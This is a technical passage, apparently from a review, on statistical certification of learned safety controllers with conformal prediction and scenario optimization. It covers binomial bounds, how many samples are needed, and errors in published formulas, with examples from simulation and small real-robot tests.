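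*Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos, 2025) connects the two methods in both directions. To get from scenario optimization to conformal prediction, it treats ranking as the one-variable problem and recovers both the average guarantee and the sample-conditional one. For the other direction, it takes a scenario problem with d variables and no discards, uses the amount by which each sample violates its constraint as the conformal score, and sets α to d/(N + 1). The conformal guarantee then becomes the known result that the violation probability is at most d/(N + 1) on average. The second direction is less obvious because it applies a method for checking a finished prediction to the solution of a design problem. This derivation covers only problems in which exactly d samples always determine the solution.

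One theorem by O'Sullivan and colleagues is easy to misread. It uses the same ε for the error rate that sets the threshold and for the bound on V, then computes the confidence from the sum. The theorem is correct, but the confidence is low. It is only 58 per cent with N = 19 and ε = 0.1, by the calculation above, and it settles near 50 per cent with more samples. In a remark after the theorem, they treat the error rate and the bound as separate numbers.

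Calafiore (2026), whose main title is also *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, extends the second direction to designs that discard samples. The new scenario and the N old ones form an enlarged sample of N + 1 interchangeable scenarios. The new scenario can violate the design only if, in the enlarged sample, it would be one of the k discarded scenarios or one of those that determine the solution. If at most d scenarios determine the solution, the chance of this is at most (k + d)/(N + 1). For the boat's threshold with 19 samples, one discard (k = 1) and one variable (d = 1), this bound is 2/20, again 0.1.

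Calafiore says that this gives an average guarantee and no new formula for the confidence. The more practical part is a rule for combining certificates. Suppose an engineer certifies the boat's distance from the boulders and its cost budget separately, each with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01. Then the probability that a new run breaks either limit is at most 0.10, with confidence at least 98 per cent. This holds even if both certificates come from the same rollouts and the distance and the cost are dependent.

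#### When the beta law fails

Later the same year, Calafiore (2026) explained in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* why the same distribution turns up in both fields. The explanation rests on the set of samples that decide the result, which Calafiore calls the boundary. For a threshold, the boundary is the l worst samples, made up of the l − 1 beyond the threshold and the one that sets it. A new run scores below the threshold exactly when it would join the boundary if the engineer added it to the sample. V follows Beta(s, N + 1 − s) for any method that has this property, provided that the boundary always has the same size s and that dropping an accepted sample outside the boundary leaves the boundary unchanged. The design problem does not have to be convex.

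If the size of the boundary varies from sample to sample, the beta law generally fails. Suppose the engineer gives each run two scores, its distance from the boulders and its unspent budget, and accepts a new run if it does at least as well on both as some sampled run. The boundary then consists of the sampled runs that mark the edge of the accepted region, and their number depends on chance. The law can fail even with one sample, when the boundary has size one and the law gives an average V of 1/2. A new run beats the sampled run on distance half the time and on budget half the time. If the two scores are independent, it beats the sampled run on both only a quarter of the time, so the average V is 3/4.

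Calafiore derives the exact distribution for such cases. It depends on how the chance of each boundary size changes as the sample grows, so the observed size alone is not enough to calculate it. An engineer who knows only that the boundary never has more than s samples can still use the ordinary sum with l = s as an upper limit on the chance of a false bound.

### Mistakes in use and in print

The rounding in l can leave the engineer with no finite threshold. With N = 19 and α = 0.04, (N + 1) × α is 0.8, so l = 0, and no score has that rank. The threshold is then minus infinity, so the method accepts every run, and the guarantee holds but is useless. Software that returns the worst score instead, without warning, gives an average V of 0.05, above the 0.04 that the user asked for. A finite threshold needs at least 1/α − 1 samples, which is 24 for α = 0.04 and 9,999 for α = 0.0001.

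A misprint in the paper by Tayal and colleagues is more dangerous, because it gives an answer that looks like a strong certificate. The sum is correct in their safety theorem, but it starts at i = 1 in two appendix equations and in their second theorem, which limits the loss of performance. Starting at i = 1 drops the term (1 − ε)ᴺ, the chance that the sample contains no run from the worst share. For 19 samples, l = 2 and ε = 0.001, the correct sum is 0.9998, so the bound V ≤ 0.001 is almost certainly false. The misprinted sum is 0.019, so an engineer who relied on it would state that bound with 98 per cent confidence. With l = 1 the misprinted sum has no terms, and any ε passes.

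The omission does not harm their own results, because with 300,000 samples and ε = 0.001 the missing term is about 10⁻¹³⁰, far below their β of 10⁻¹⁰. But readers who copy the formula for a small test could get a wrong answer.

The same paper has a smaller mistake at the other end of the sum. The main text defines the error rate as the fraction of sampled runs that are violations, k/N, which makes l equal to k. The appendix proof instead uses (k + 1)/(N + 1), which makes l equal to k + 1 and matches the sum in Lin and Bansal's theorem. The 19-sample case can be used to test code. With one sample beyond the threshold and ε = 0.2, the correct answer is 0.083. Starting the sum at i = 1 gives 0.068, and stopping it one term early gives 0.014.

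A third problem concerns a closed formula. Dietrich and colleagues look for a setting in which conformal prediction and scenario optimization share one ε and keep the same number of samples. Their Proposition 1 gives

ε = A − √(A² − 1), where A = 1 + N × ln(1/β)

For N = 100 and β = 0.05, the formula gives an ε of about 0.0017, but the smallest error rate that allows a finite threshold with 100 samples is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The formula therefore gives l = 0, and the number of samples to discard, ε × (N + 1) − 1, is about −0.83. More samples do not help, because the formula gives ε below 1/(N + 1) for every N whenever β is less than about 0.6. It therefore works only for a confidence below about 40 per cent.

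The algebra in Dietrich and colleagues' proof is sound, but the problem is their requirement that the error rate equal the bound. Under the beta distribution, this makes the chance of a false bound around one half, apart from small rounding effects. No choice of N reduces that chance to a small β, except one that makes l zero. They report that solving their two conditions together is "numerically unstable", and they attribute this to the size of the numbers involved.

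Their experiment does not use the formula, but the same confusion affects its interpretation. They compare the two methods on a simulated oscillator with 1,047 samples, β = 10⁻⁹ and a rate of 0.05. The scenario method discards 6 samples and hardly changes the set of states it is meant to correct, while the conformal method leaves 51 samples outside and shrinks the set much more. They conclude that scenario optimization makes an equivalent adjustment with fewer samples. However, the two sets carry different guarantees. The scenario method must keep V at or below 0.05, whereas they chose the conformal sample size to keep V within 0.05 of its target, which allows values up to 0.10. If both methods discard 51 samples, or both discard 6, they have the same sum and produce the same set.

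## What happens as the number of samples grows

Suppose an engineer fixes α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 and keeps adding rollouts. The exact sum gives the smallest bound ε for each N, but approximating the beta distribution by a normal distribution makes it easier to see how fast the bound falls and where it levels off.

### The square-root rate

When (N + 1) × α is a whole number, the beta distribution of V has mean α, and its variance simplifies to α(1 − α)/(N + 2), the form that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, use. With many samples, this distribution is close to a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. A normal variable lies more than z standard deviations above its mean with probability β, where z is the normal quantile for 1 − β. It is 1.645 for β = 0.05, 6.36 for β = 10⁻¹⁰ and 8.22 for β = 10⁻¹⁶. The engineer wants a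 bound that V exceeds with probability at most β, so the bound is the mean plus z standard deviations. Writing N for N + 2, which makes no practical difference, gives

ε ≈ α + z × √(α(1 − α)/N)

The second term is the margin for an unlucky sample. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N because the standard deviation of a count grows only with the square root of N. Among 100 rollouts, an average of ten come from the worst tenth of all runs, with a standard deviation of three, or 3 percentage points. Among 10,000 rollouts, the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 30, or 0.3 percentage points. A hundred times as many samples therefore cut the margin to a tenth, and four times as many halve it.

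The table compares the formula with the exact sum for α = 0.1. The last column gives the exact sum for a much smaller β.

| Number of samples (N) | ε from the formula, β = 0.05 | Exact ε, β = 0.05 | Exact ε, β = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1493 | 0.1518 | 0.3740 |
| 1,000 | 0.1156 | 0.1159 | 0.1704 |
| 10,000 | 0.1049 | 0.1050 | 0.1201 |
| 100,000 | 0.1016 | 0.1016 | 0.1061 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1005 | 0.1005 | 0.1019 |

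At β = 0.05, the first 900 extra rollouts lower the bound by about 0.036. The last 900,000 lower it by about 0.001.

### Choosing the number of samples in advance

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends about 1,000 samples for most purposes, because with α = 0.1 the violation probability then usually lies between 0.08 and 0.12. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) reports that about 96 per cent of the beta distribution falls in that range.

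That advice suits predictions for which an error rate near one in ten is tolerable, but it does not carry over to collisions. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for judging a margin relative to the size of the probability. A margin of 0.02 is modest for a probability of 0.1 but useless for a probability of 0.0001, because the margin is 200 times larger than the probability. With α = 0.1 and 1,000 samples, the standard deviation of V is a little under a tenth of α. To get the same relative precision at α = 0.0001, the engineer needs about 1.1 million samples.

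Dietrich and colleagues chose their sample sizes according to how close they wanted V to be to its target. With α = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁹, they needed 72,347 samples to hold V within 0.005 of the target and 1,047 to hold it within 0.05. The second window is ten times as wide, so at the square-root rate it would need a hundredth as many samples, but the number falls only about 69-fold. Solving the formula for N, with β split between the two sides of the window, gives about 70,900 and 709 samples, which are about 2 per cent and 32 per cent too low, respectively. With only 709 samples, the chance that V exceeds 0.10 is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is 300 times the chosen β.

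### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes a symmetric bell curve, but the beta distribution is lopsided when few samples lie beyond the threshold. The formula's accuracy therefore depends on N × α, the expected number of samples in the worst share, and not on N alone. Statisticians commonly require an expected count of at least 5 or 10 to use the normal approximation. That is enough for β = 0.05 but not for tiny values of β, which depend on the far tail, where the bell curve and the beta distribution differ most. In the case with 709 samples, the formula is still inaccurate even though the expected count is 35.

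The failure is much worse when α is also very small. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.001, the threshold is the worst score and the exact sum has only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ. For β = 0.05, the formula gives 0.0026 and the exact bound is 0.0030. For β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives 0.0074 and the exact bound is 0.0228. The true chance that V exceeds 0.0074 is about 6 × 10⁻⁴, six million times the stated β.

In cases like these the formula gives a bound that is too low, which is dangerous. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) gives the same warning to control engineers who estimate how often a system violates a requirement when its parameters vary. Because such violations are usually rare, the real confidence of a normal approximation can be well below the stated confidence, even with a very large sample.

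Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, derives a better approximation. He works with the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the largest failure probability still compatible with a given count of failures. For a count of l − 1 failures in N trials, this bound solves the same sum as the conformal threshold. With p = (l − 1)/N, his formula is

ε ≈ p + z × √(p(1 − p)/N) + ((1 − 2p) × z² + 2 − p)/(3N)

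The last term grows with z², so it matters most when β is tiny. For α = 0.1, N = 1,000 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the simple formula gives 0.1603, Thulin's gives 0.1705, and the exact value is 0.1704. Thulin considers his formula good for about 40 samples or more, but with 50 samples it loses its two-decimal accuracy for counts of 0, 1 or 2, which are the counts a good controller produces in a small test. Both formulas are useful for planning a test and understanding how the bound behaves, but the certificate should come from the exact sum.

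### Small jumps from rounding

The exact bound falls unevenly as N grows, because the threshold is the l-th worst score and l has to be a whole number. With α = 0.1, l is 10 for every N from 99 to 108 and becomes 11 at N = 109. For β = 0.05, each extra rollout tightens the bound while l stays at 10, from 0.1533 at N = 99 to 0.1409 at N = 108. At N = 109 the threshold moves to the eleventh worst score and the bound rises to 0.1506.

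With 108 rollouts, the threshold is stricter than α = 0.1 requires, and V averages 10/109, or about 0.092. At N = 109 the average returns to exactly 0.1, so the increase doesn't mean that the 109th rollout did harm.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates prove that, without ties, rounding lowers the average V by at most 1/(N + 1). The jumps therefore shrink faster than the margin does, from about 0.01 near N = 100 to about 0.001 near N = 1,000. Engineers can avoid the jumps by choosing N so that (N + 1) × α is a whole number, as with 99 or 999 samples for α = 0.1. When two certificates use different numbers of samples, comparing l/(N + 1) is fairer than comparing the nominal α.

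### Confidence becomes cheap

With 100 samples, reducing β from 0.05 to 10⁻¹⁰ raises the bound from 0.15 to 0.37. With a million samples, the same reduction raises it from 0.1005 to 0.1019. The quantile z grows very slowly as β shrinks, and it multiplies a term that shrinks as N grows.

The same relationship holds in the other direction. If the engineer keeps α = 0.1 and always claims ε = 0.12, the chance of a false bound is about 2 per cent with 1,000 samples. With 10,000 samples it is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Solving Vovk's Hoeffding formula for β gives an upper limit on this chance that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates also state,

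e^(−2N(ε − α)²)

The bound falls exponentially in N, from 0.45 at 1,000 samples to 0.0003 at 10,000. It is loose here because it has to hold for every α, including α = 0.5, where V varies most.

Lin and Bansal's three-car test shows the effect on a real certificate. Of its 3,684,118 rollouts, 731 were unsafe, a share of 0.000198. Solving the sum with i running from 0 to 731 gives the following bounds.

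| Confidence parameter (β) | Violation bound (ε) | ε as a multiple of the observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000208 | 1.05 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000236 | 1.19 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000249 | 1.26 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.000265 | 1.34 |

From the top row to the bottom, the chance of a false bound falls by a factor of 10¹⁵, and the bound rises by about 27 per cent. The standard deviation of a count of 731 is about 27, or 3.7 per cent of the count. The margin is 1.28 standard deviations for β = 0.1 and 8.22 for β = 10⁻¹⁶, plus a small correction for the skew of the distribution.

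Higher confidence raises the bound only slightly here because there are many failures, and a large N helps by producing more of them. If the same controller had failed once in only 5,040 rollouts, the observed share of failures would still be 0.000198, but the bound would be 0.00077 for β = 0.1 and 0.0080 for β = 10⁻¹⁶, about ten times as high.

Tayal and colleagues make a similar trade, using 300,000 rollouts and β = 10⁻¹⁰ for each certificate. For the boat they set ε = 0.001. If V were exactly 0.001, the test would produce 300 unsafe runs on average. Using the exact sum, they can state the bound with up to 196 unsafe runs, and with β = 0.05 they could do so with up to 271. For a vehicle that chases another one between obstacles, they set ε = 0.01. They can then state the bound with up to about 2,660 unsafe runs, compared with an average of 3,000 if V were exactly 0.01. So with the same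 N and β, the observed rate of unsafe runs has to be about 35 per cent below ε for the boat but only about 11 per cent below it for the vehicle.

### The bound settles at the error rate

As N grows, the margin goes to zero and ε approaches α, not zero. In the table for α = 0.1, no number of samples brings the bound below 0.1. A boat with a bound of 0.102 from 100,000 rollouts is not necessarily safer than one with a bound of 0.152 from 100 rollouts. If two engineers test the same controller with these sample sizes, the average violation probability beyond their thresholds is almost the same, 0.099 with 100 samples and 0.1 with 100,000. The engineer with the larger sample only knows more precisely what the controller does.

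As the number of samples grows, the threshold converges to the score that exactly a tenth of all runs fall below. If that score corresponds to a position deep inside a boulder, more rollouts will estimate it more precisely but won't make it safe.

An engineer can drive ε towards zero by lowering α as N grows, but the threshold then moves towards the worst score that the controller produces. For example, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 might move the boat's threshold from 0.08 to −0.05. The engineer would then have a much smaller bound, but would certify only that the boat rarely goes more than 0.05 deep into a boulder, and the boat would be no safer than before.

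As the engineer samples more rollouts from a fixed candidate set and counts the failures, the bound approaches V, the true failure probability in that set. For the three cars, V is probably close to the observed failure rate of 0.0002. Lin and Bansal aim for a bound of 0.0001 in their case studies, and more rollouts from this set would almost certainly never bring the bound that low. To reach 0.0001, they would have to certify a smaller set or train a better controller.

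The same convergence appears when the engineer fixes ε instead and asks how many samples to discard. With ε = 0.05, Dietrich and colleagues discard 6 of the 1,047 samples in their small test (about 0.6 per cent) and 3,231 of the 72,347 in their large one (about 4.5 per cent). In the large test, the scenario method produces nearly the same set as the conformal method, which leaves 5 per cent of the samples beyond its threshold. Part of the gap between the methods in the small test comes from the closed formula used to calculate the number of discards. The exact sum allows 15 discards from 1,047 samples and about 3,270 from 72,347.

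### The largest set that can be certified

Because the margin shrinks, more samples can also let an engineer certify a larger set at a fixed bound. Lin and Bansal tested this on the three cars. They fixed β at 10⁻¹⁶ and looked for the largest candidate safe set with at least 99.968 per cent safety (ε = 0.00032). This set grew with N, but only up to a limit.

Lowering the level δ enlarges the set and generally lets in more states from which the controller fails. A set passes if its observed failure share is far enough below 0.00032, or 320 per million, to leave room for the margin. With one million rollouts, the exact sum allows at most 184 failures. With the 3,684,118 rollouts of the other test, it allows 907, or 246 per million, and with 100 million it allows about 305 per million. As the permitted share rises towards 320 per million, the engineer can lower δ a little further each time.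 The set stops growing once δ reaches the level at which the true failure probability is 0.00032, because any larger set fails more often than the bound permits.

The certified set grows with N only if the method tolerates some failures. An earlier method by Lin and Bansal certified only sets in which no sampled rollout was unsafe. With that method, a larger N supports a lower ε but also reveals rare failures, and the engineer must shrink the set to exclude them all. Extra rollouts then yield a stronger certificate for a smaller set, but never a larger set at the same ε.

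## What must be given up when samples are few

With millions of rollouts, an engineer can choose a tiny β and barely loosen the bound on the violation probability. With a few dozen rollouts, or even a few thousand, the desired certificate may be impossible to obtain even if every run is safe. Zero violations is the best possible test result, so it determines the smallest number of samples that can support a given bound.

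### The smallest test that can support a bound

If no rollout is unsafe, only the first term of the binomial sum remains. It is the probability that N rollouts are all safe when the violation probability is ε. The engineer may state the bound ε if

(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β

Taking logarithms and solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(1/β) / (−ln(1 − ε))

For small ε, the minimum number of clean rollouts N is roughly ln(1/β)/ε, so halving ε roughly doubles N. Squaring β also roughly doubles N, because N depends on β only through its logarithm. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.05, the minimum is 59 clean rollouts. Lowering ε to 0.025 raises it to 119, while lowering β to 0.0025 instead raises it to 117.

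The engineer can also solve for the bound that a clean test of a given size supports, which is ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

| Clean rollouts (N) | ε at β = 0.05 | ε at β = 0.001 | Confidence in the claim V ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 64% |
| 50 | 0.058 | 0.13 | 92% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.067 | 99.4% |
| 299 | 0.010 | 0.023 | above 99.99% |

A controller that fails once in 20 runs on average has a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 runs without a failure, so 20 clean runs support the claim V ≤ 0.05 with only 64 per cent confidence. For β = 0.05, *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the shortcut ε ≈ 3/N, which works because ln(20) is almost exactly 3.

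*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) recommends a very small β, such as 10⁻³, because the bound changes only slowly with β. This is good advice for a test with many violations, but in a small test with none, the bound is nearly proportional to ln(1/β). For 50 rollouts without a violation, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.001 raises ε from 0.058 to 0.13.

Each violation increases the number of rollouts required. For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.05, the engineer needs 59 rollouts if none violates, 93 if one does and 124 if two do. For β = 0.10, the numbers are 45, 77 and 105. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying reinforcement-learning policies as black boxes, uses the exact binomial bound for such tests.

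The engineer has to choose the length of the test beforehand. Suppose an engineer runs 59 rollouts, sees one failure, and then adds 34 more to reach the 93 needed when one failure is allowed. If V is exactly 0.05, this procedure certifies the controller if there are no failures in the first 59 rollouts (a 4.8 per cent chance) or one failure there and none in the next 34 (2.6 per cent). The chance of a false certificate is therefore about 7.5 per cent instead of 5.

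### Three possible concessions

Suppose an engineer wants to certify the boat with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.05 from 100 rollouts. The sum then allows at most one unsafe run, but the controller typically produces about four. The engineer can accept lower confidence, state a larger ε, or require a smaller error rate α.

If the engineer plans to accept up to four unsafe runs and still claims V ≤ 0.05, confidence in the claim falls to 56 per cent. A controller with V just above 0.05 would pass this test 44 per cent of the time. The stated bound on V is unchanged, so only a reader who checks β will see the loss.

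The engineer can accept a larger ε. With four unsafe runs in 100 and β = 0.05, the exact bound is 0.089. The certificate then states a weaker guarantee, but the engineer has changed neither the controller nor the set of starting states.

If four of 100 rollouts are unsafe, zero lies between the fourth and fifth worst scores, which corresponds to α = 5/101, or about 0.05. To claim ε = 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the engineer must reduce α to 2/101, or about 0.02, which allows only one unsafe rollout. With the same controller, this means choosing a stricter level, so that the controller fails less often in the smaller set of starting states that remains. For a 90 per cent chance of passing a fresh test of 100 rollouts, that set needs a true violation probability of about 0.005, a tenth of the bound the engineer wants to state. The engineer therefore gives up many starting states from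 which the controller would almost always have been safe.

Methods that set a threshold on a score, with no candidate safe set, make the same concession by moving the threshold. *CPNav* (2026) guides a robot that searches an unfamiliar environment for a given object, and uses 500 calibration episodes to set the threshold that decides which moves are admissible. To make the guarantee hold with 99 per cent confidence, it replaces the target rate α with a stricter one calculated from the beta distribution. If the target is 10 per cent, for example, the ordinary rule leaves 49 of the 500 episodes beyond the threshold, while the stricter rule leaves 34, which lowers α from 0.10 to about 0.07. This loosens the threshold, so the robot has to treat more moves as admissible.

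Not every method makes this correction. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the disagreement among an ensemble of neural networks to recognise unfamiliar situations. It sets the disagreement threshold from 500 samples for a simulated car, 100 for a robot that plucks a block and 30 for a robot that plays Jenga. The paper gives the beta distribution of the resulting coverage but keeps α at the average target of 0.05 for the car and the block and 0.10 for Jenga. With 95 per cent confidence, the exact sum bounds the violation probability only at 0.067 for the car, 0.089 for the block and 0.195 for Jenga. There is also a 15 per cent chance that the Jenga threshold gives a violation probability above 0.15.

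*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) finds the same weakness in small calibration sets of synthetic data and corrects for it by changing the rank used to set the threshold.

### The boat's certificate with fewer samples

Tayal and colleagues certify the boat with ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁰. The table uses the same ε and β but reduces the number of samples, N. The last column gives the true violation probability at which a candidate set would pass the test nine times out of ten.

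| Number of samples (N) | Average unsafe runs if V = 0.001 | Unsafe runs permitted | Corresponding α | V needed to pass 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000,000 | 3,000 | about 2,660 | 0.00089 | 0.00086 |
| 300,000 | 300 | 196 | 0.00066 | 0.00060 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 42 | 0.00043 | 0.00035 |
| 30,000 | 30 | 2 | 0.00010 | 0.00004 |
| 23,015 | 23 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0.000005 |
| below 23,015 | below 23 | none suffices | – | – |

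With three million samples, a controller can fail in testing at a rate close to ε and still be certified. With 30,000, its failure rate in testing can be at most a tenth of ε. With 23,015, the minimum, a single unsafe run prevents certification, so a controller needs a true failure rate about 200 times lower than ε to pass reliably. Testing with the minimum number of samples is a poor plan unless the engineer already has reason to think that failures are extremely rare.

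Below 23,015 samples, the test fails even with no unsafe runs, so making the level stricter no longer helps. The engineer has to accept lower confidence or a looser bound. With 3,000 clean samples, for example, the engineer can keep β = 10⁻¹⁰ and state ε = 0.0076, keep ε = 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence, or choose a setting in between, such as ε = 0.0023 with 99.9 per cent confidence.

The bound of 0.0076 also appears in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026), which addresses when a simple model may stand in for an expensive one. There it comes from 300 clean samples at 90 per cent confidence. The two figures agree because (0.1)^(1/300) and (10⁻¹⁰)^(1/3000) are the same number. Ten times as many clean samples can reduce the chance of error from 0.1 to 10⁻¹⁰ without changing ε.

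### Searching for the level

An engineer who shrinks the candidate set has to find out how far to shrink it, which Tayal and colleagues do with a search. Low values are safe in their convention, so a stricter level is more negative.

They first draw N states from the candidate set at level 0 and run the controller from each. Among the states whose rollouts were unsafe, they find the lowest learned value, δ₀. Every sampled state with a value below δ₀ was safe, so δ₀ is the strictest level they need to consider. They then choose a list of levels between δ₀ and 0. At each level they count the violations among the samples inside the set, convert the count to α, and solve the binomial sum for ε. The search is meant to return the loosest level for which ε still meets the target. (The printed pseudocode needs repair before use, because its inner loop repeats the same calculation and never ends once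 the condition holds.)

The number of samples changes during this search. If a stricter set contains four fifths of the 300,000 original samples, N for that set is 240,000, and the boat's target permits 147 unsafe runs instead of 196. The theorem requires N samples from the set being certified, so the engineer has to recount at each level or draw new samples. Dividing by 300,000 instead understates the failure rate. Trying many levels on the same samples can also lower the real confidence.

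Tayal and colleagues report the following levels for their three systems.

| System | N | ε | β | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat in a current | 300,000 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| Vehicle chasing another between five obstacles | 300,000 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | −0.04 |
| Five robots passing one another | 300,000 | 0.001 | 10⁻¹⁰ | −0.09 |

The boat needs no correction, so its whole candidate set at level 0 is certified. The five robots reach the same ε and β only with a stricter level. For the vehicle, Tayal and colleagues accept an ε ten times as large and still need a stricter level. The levels are hard to compare because each value function has its own scale. A level of −0.09 could remove a thin strip along the edge of one set and a large part of another.

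They use a similar search to certify performance. For each of 300,000 safe starting states, they compare the cost that the value function predicts with the cost that the controller incurs, and divide the difference by the largest possible cost. They then discard the largest of these errors, one at a time, for as long as ε stays within its target. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the error is at most 0.136 for the boat, 0.137 for the vehicle and 0.068 for the five robots. A smaller sample would allow fewer discards, so the engineer would have to state a larger error bound.

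### What a stricter level costs

Lin and Bansal measured how much of the candidate set an engineer can lose by requiring a very small ε. In the three-car problem, with β = 10⁻¹⁶, a set covering 0.56 of the state space was certified as 99.999 per cent safe. When they lowered the required safety level to 99.974 per cent, the certified volume rose to 0.81.

The smaller set is the largest one in which no sampled rollout was unsafe. Proving its bound of ε = 10⁻⁵ at β = 10⁻¹⁶ takes at least 3,684,118 samples with no violations, which is exactly the number of rollouts in the test with 731 violations, so no tighter bound is possible at that sample size. With 731 violations, the exact sum gives ε = 0.000265, which matches the looser claim. The larger set therefore gained volume by allowing about 731 unsafe rollouts among 3.7 million.

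The average does not show where these failures occur. If the smaller set contains almost none of them and the sampling is uniform, nearly all of them must lie in the quarter of the state space that the engineer added. A start in that region would fail about once in 1,600 runs, compared with about once in 5,000 over the whole certified set. The 99.974 per cent is therefore not a reliable figure for an engineer who expects the cars to start mostly there.

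A modest increase in ε recovers most of the lost volume. In a case study of the same three cars, Lin and Bansal certified a volume of 0.782 with ε = 10⁻⁴. Raising ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ adds about 0.22 to the volume, and raising it further to 0.00026 adds only about 0.03.

Shrinking the set can also fail. Lin and Bansal tried to certify a rocket that has to land while avoiding no-go zones, again with ε = 10⁻⁴, but no level of the value function gave a usable set that met the target. They obtained one only after retraining the function on rollout results.

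Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, measured this loss on a similar three-car problem. They used three million rollouts to choose a stricter level for a learned control barrier function, aiming for a safety probability between 98.5 and 99.5 per cent. They then compared the function's labels with simulated runs, using three settings for how fast the controller may approach the edge of the safe set. In these runs the controller steered each car towards its goal and intervened only where the barrier function required it. With the original level, 0.8 to 2.2 per cent of cases were wrongly labelled safe and none wrongly labelled unsafe. With the stricter level, no case was wrongly labelled safe, but 6.8 to 16.0 per cent were wrongly labelled unsafe, with the highest rate at the most aggressive setting.

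When the cars followed only the learned safety policy, with no goal to reach, no case was wrongly labelled safe even before the correction. The correction's stricter level still raised the share wrongly labelled unsafe from 0.4 per cent to between 7.4 and 11.2 per cent. Here the engineer gains a formal guarantee but loses part of the safe set, and the cars' behaviour does not visibly change.

### Tens of trials on real robots

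The tests with thousands or millions of rollouts all took place in simulation. A real robot can do only one run at a time, and someone usually has to reset the scene and record the result after each run. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) says that most studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 real trials.

Small samples leave a wide range of possible failure rates. Gao and colleagues calculate that 20 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 13.9 per cent on the failure probability at 95 per cent confidence, and that 50 give 5.8 per cent. They also cite a diffusion policy, a controller that generates its actions by gradually removing noise, which succeeded in 38 of 50 trials, a failure rate of 24 per cent. The 95 per cent lower bound on its success rate is 0.641, so it could fail in up to 36 per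 cent of runs. The method used for that bound adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes to tighten the result, but this made almost no difference here, since the ordinary exact bound is about 0.640.

Comparing two controllers takes even more trials. Gao and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 independent trials per controller, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference (the power). With 20 trials each, those rates correspond to 12 and 14 successes, a difference that chance alone can easily produce.

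*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, describes how a team at the Toyota Research Institute ran 50 hardware trials and 200 simulated trials for each combination of task, policy and condition. The operators did not know which policy they were testing. The survey estimates that it takes about 100 real trials to report a single success rate to within ten percentage points. With 50 trials, the margin is about 14 points in the worst case, when the success rate is near one half. The survey also notes that a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the engineer tests, however many runs each object gets. Ten runs with each of five cups are far from equivalent to 50 independent samples of cups.

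Badithela and colleagues apply this rule. They trained a diffusion policy to pick up a tomato and place it on a plate, then tested it on other objects, most of them toy kitchen items. For each object they ran the robot from five starting positions and averaged the scores, giving partial credit when the robot grasped the object but didn't place it correctly. Each object counts as one sample, which takes five physical runs. With 60 objects, and so 300 runs, the 90 per cent confidence interval for the average score was 0.187 wide. Adding as many as 700 simulated objects reduced the width to 0.16.

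The same study includes a rough counterpart of a stricter level. Badithela and colleagues report results for a second policy, trained on several objects, from four starting positions and then from only three of them. The policy succeeded more often from those three than from the fourth. The researchers left out the fourth position to study a case in which simulation predicts real results badly, but an engineer could do the same to get a better certificate that covers fewer starting positions.

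Some hardware tests are smaller still. *ActProbe* (2026) tests an early failure detector on a humanoid robot that has to pick up a pear or a milk carton and place it in a dish, with 12 trials per task. Even if all 12 trials succeeded, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 22 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The detector's threshold uses α = 0.15 and comes entirely from simulated runs, so it does not depend on the 12 trials.

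Very small samples can also mislead by chance. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) gives an example of eight simulated attempts at fitting a peg into a hole, where the true success rate is 0.55 but only one attempt succeeds. An exact 95 per cent interval for this result has an upper limit of 0.527, below the true rate. A result this bad or worse has a probability of about 1.8 per cent, which is within the error that the interval allows.

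An engineer can run fewer trials by stopping early, if the statistical test allows it. Gao and colleagues describe a sequential test that compares two policies with 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier methods with the same error control. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports needing up to 70 per cent fewer trials than fixed-length tests. Part of that reduction comes from scoring the robot's progress on the task as well as whether it succeeded. These reductions apply to deciding which of two policies is better, and bounding the probability of a rare failure at 10⁻⁴ takes far more runs.

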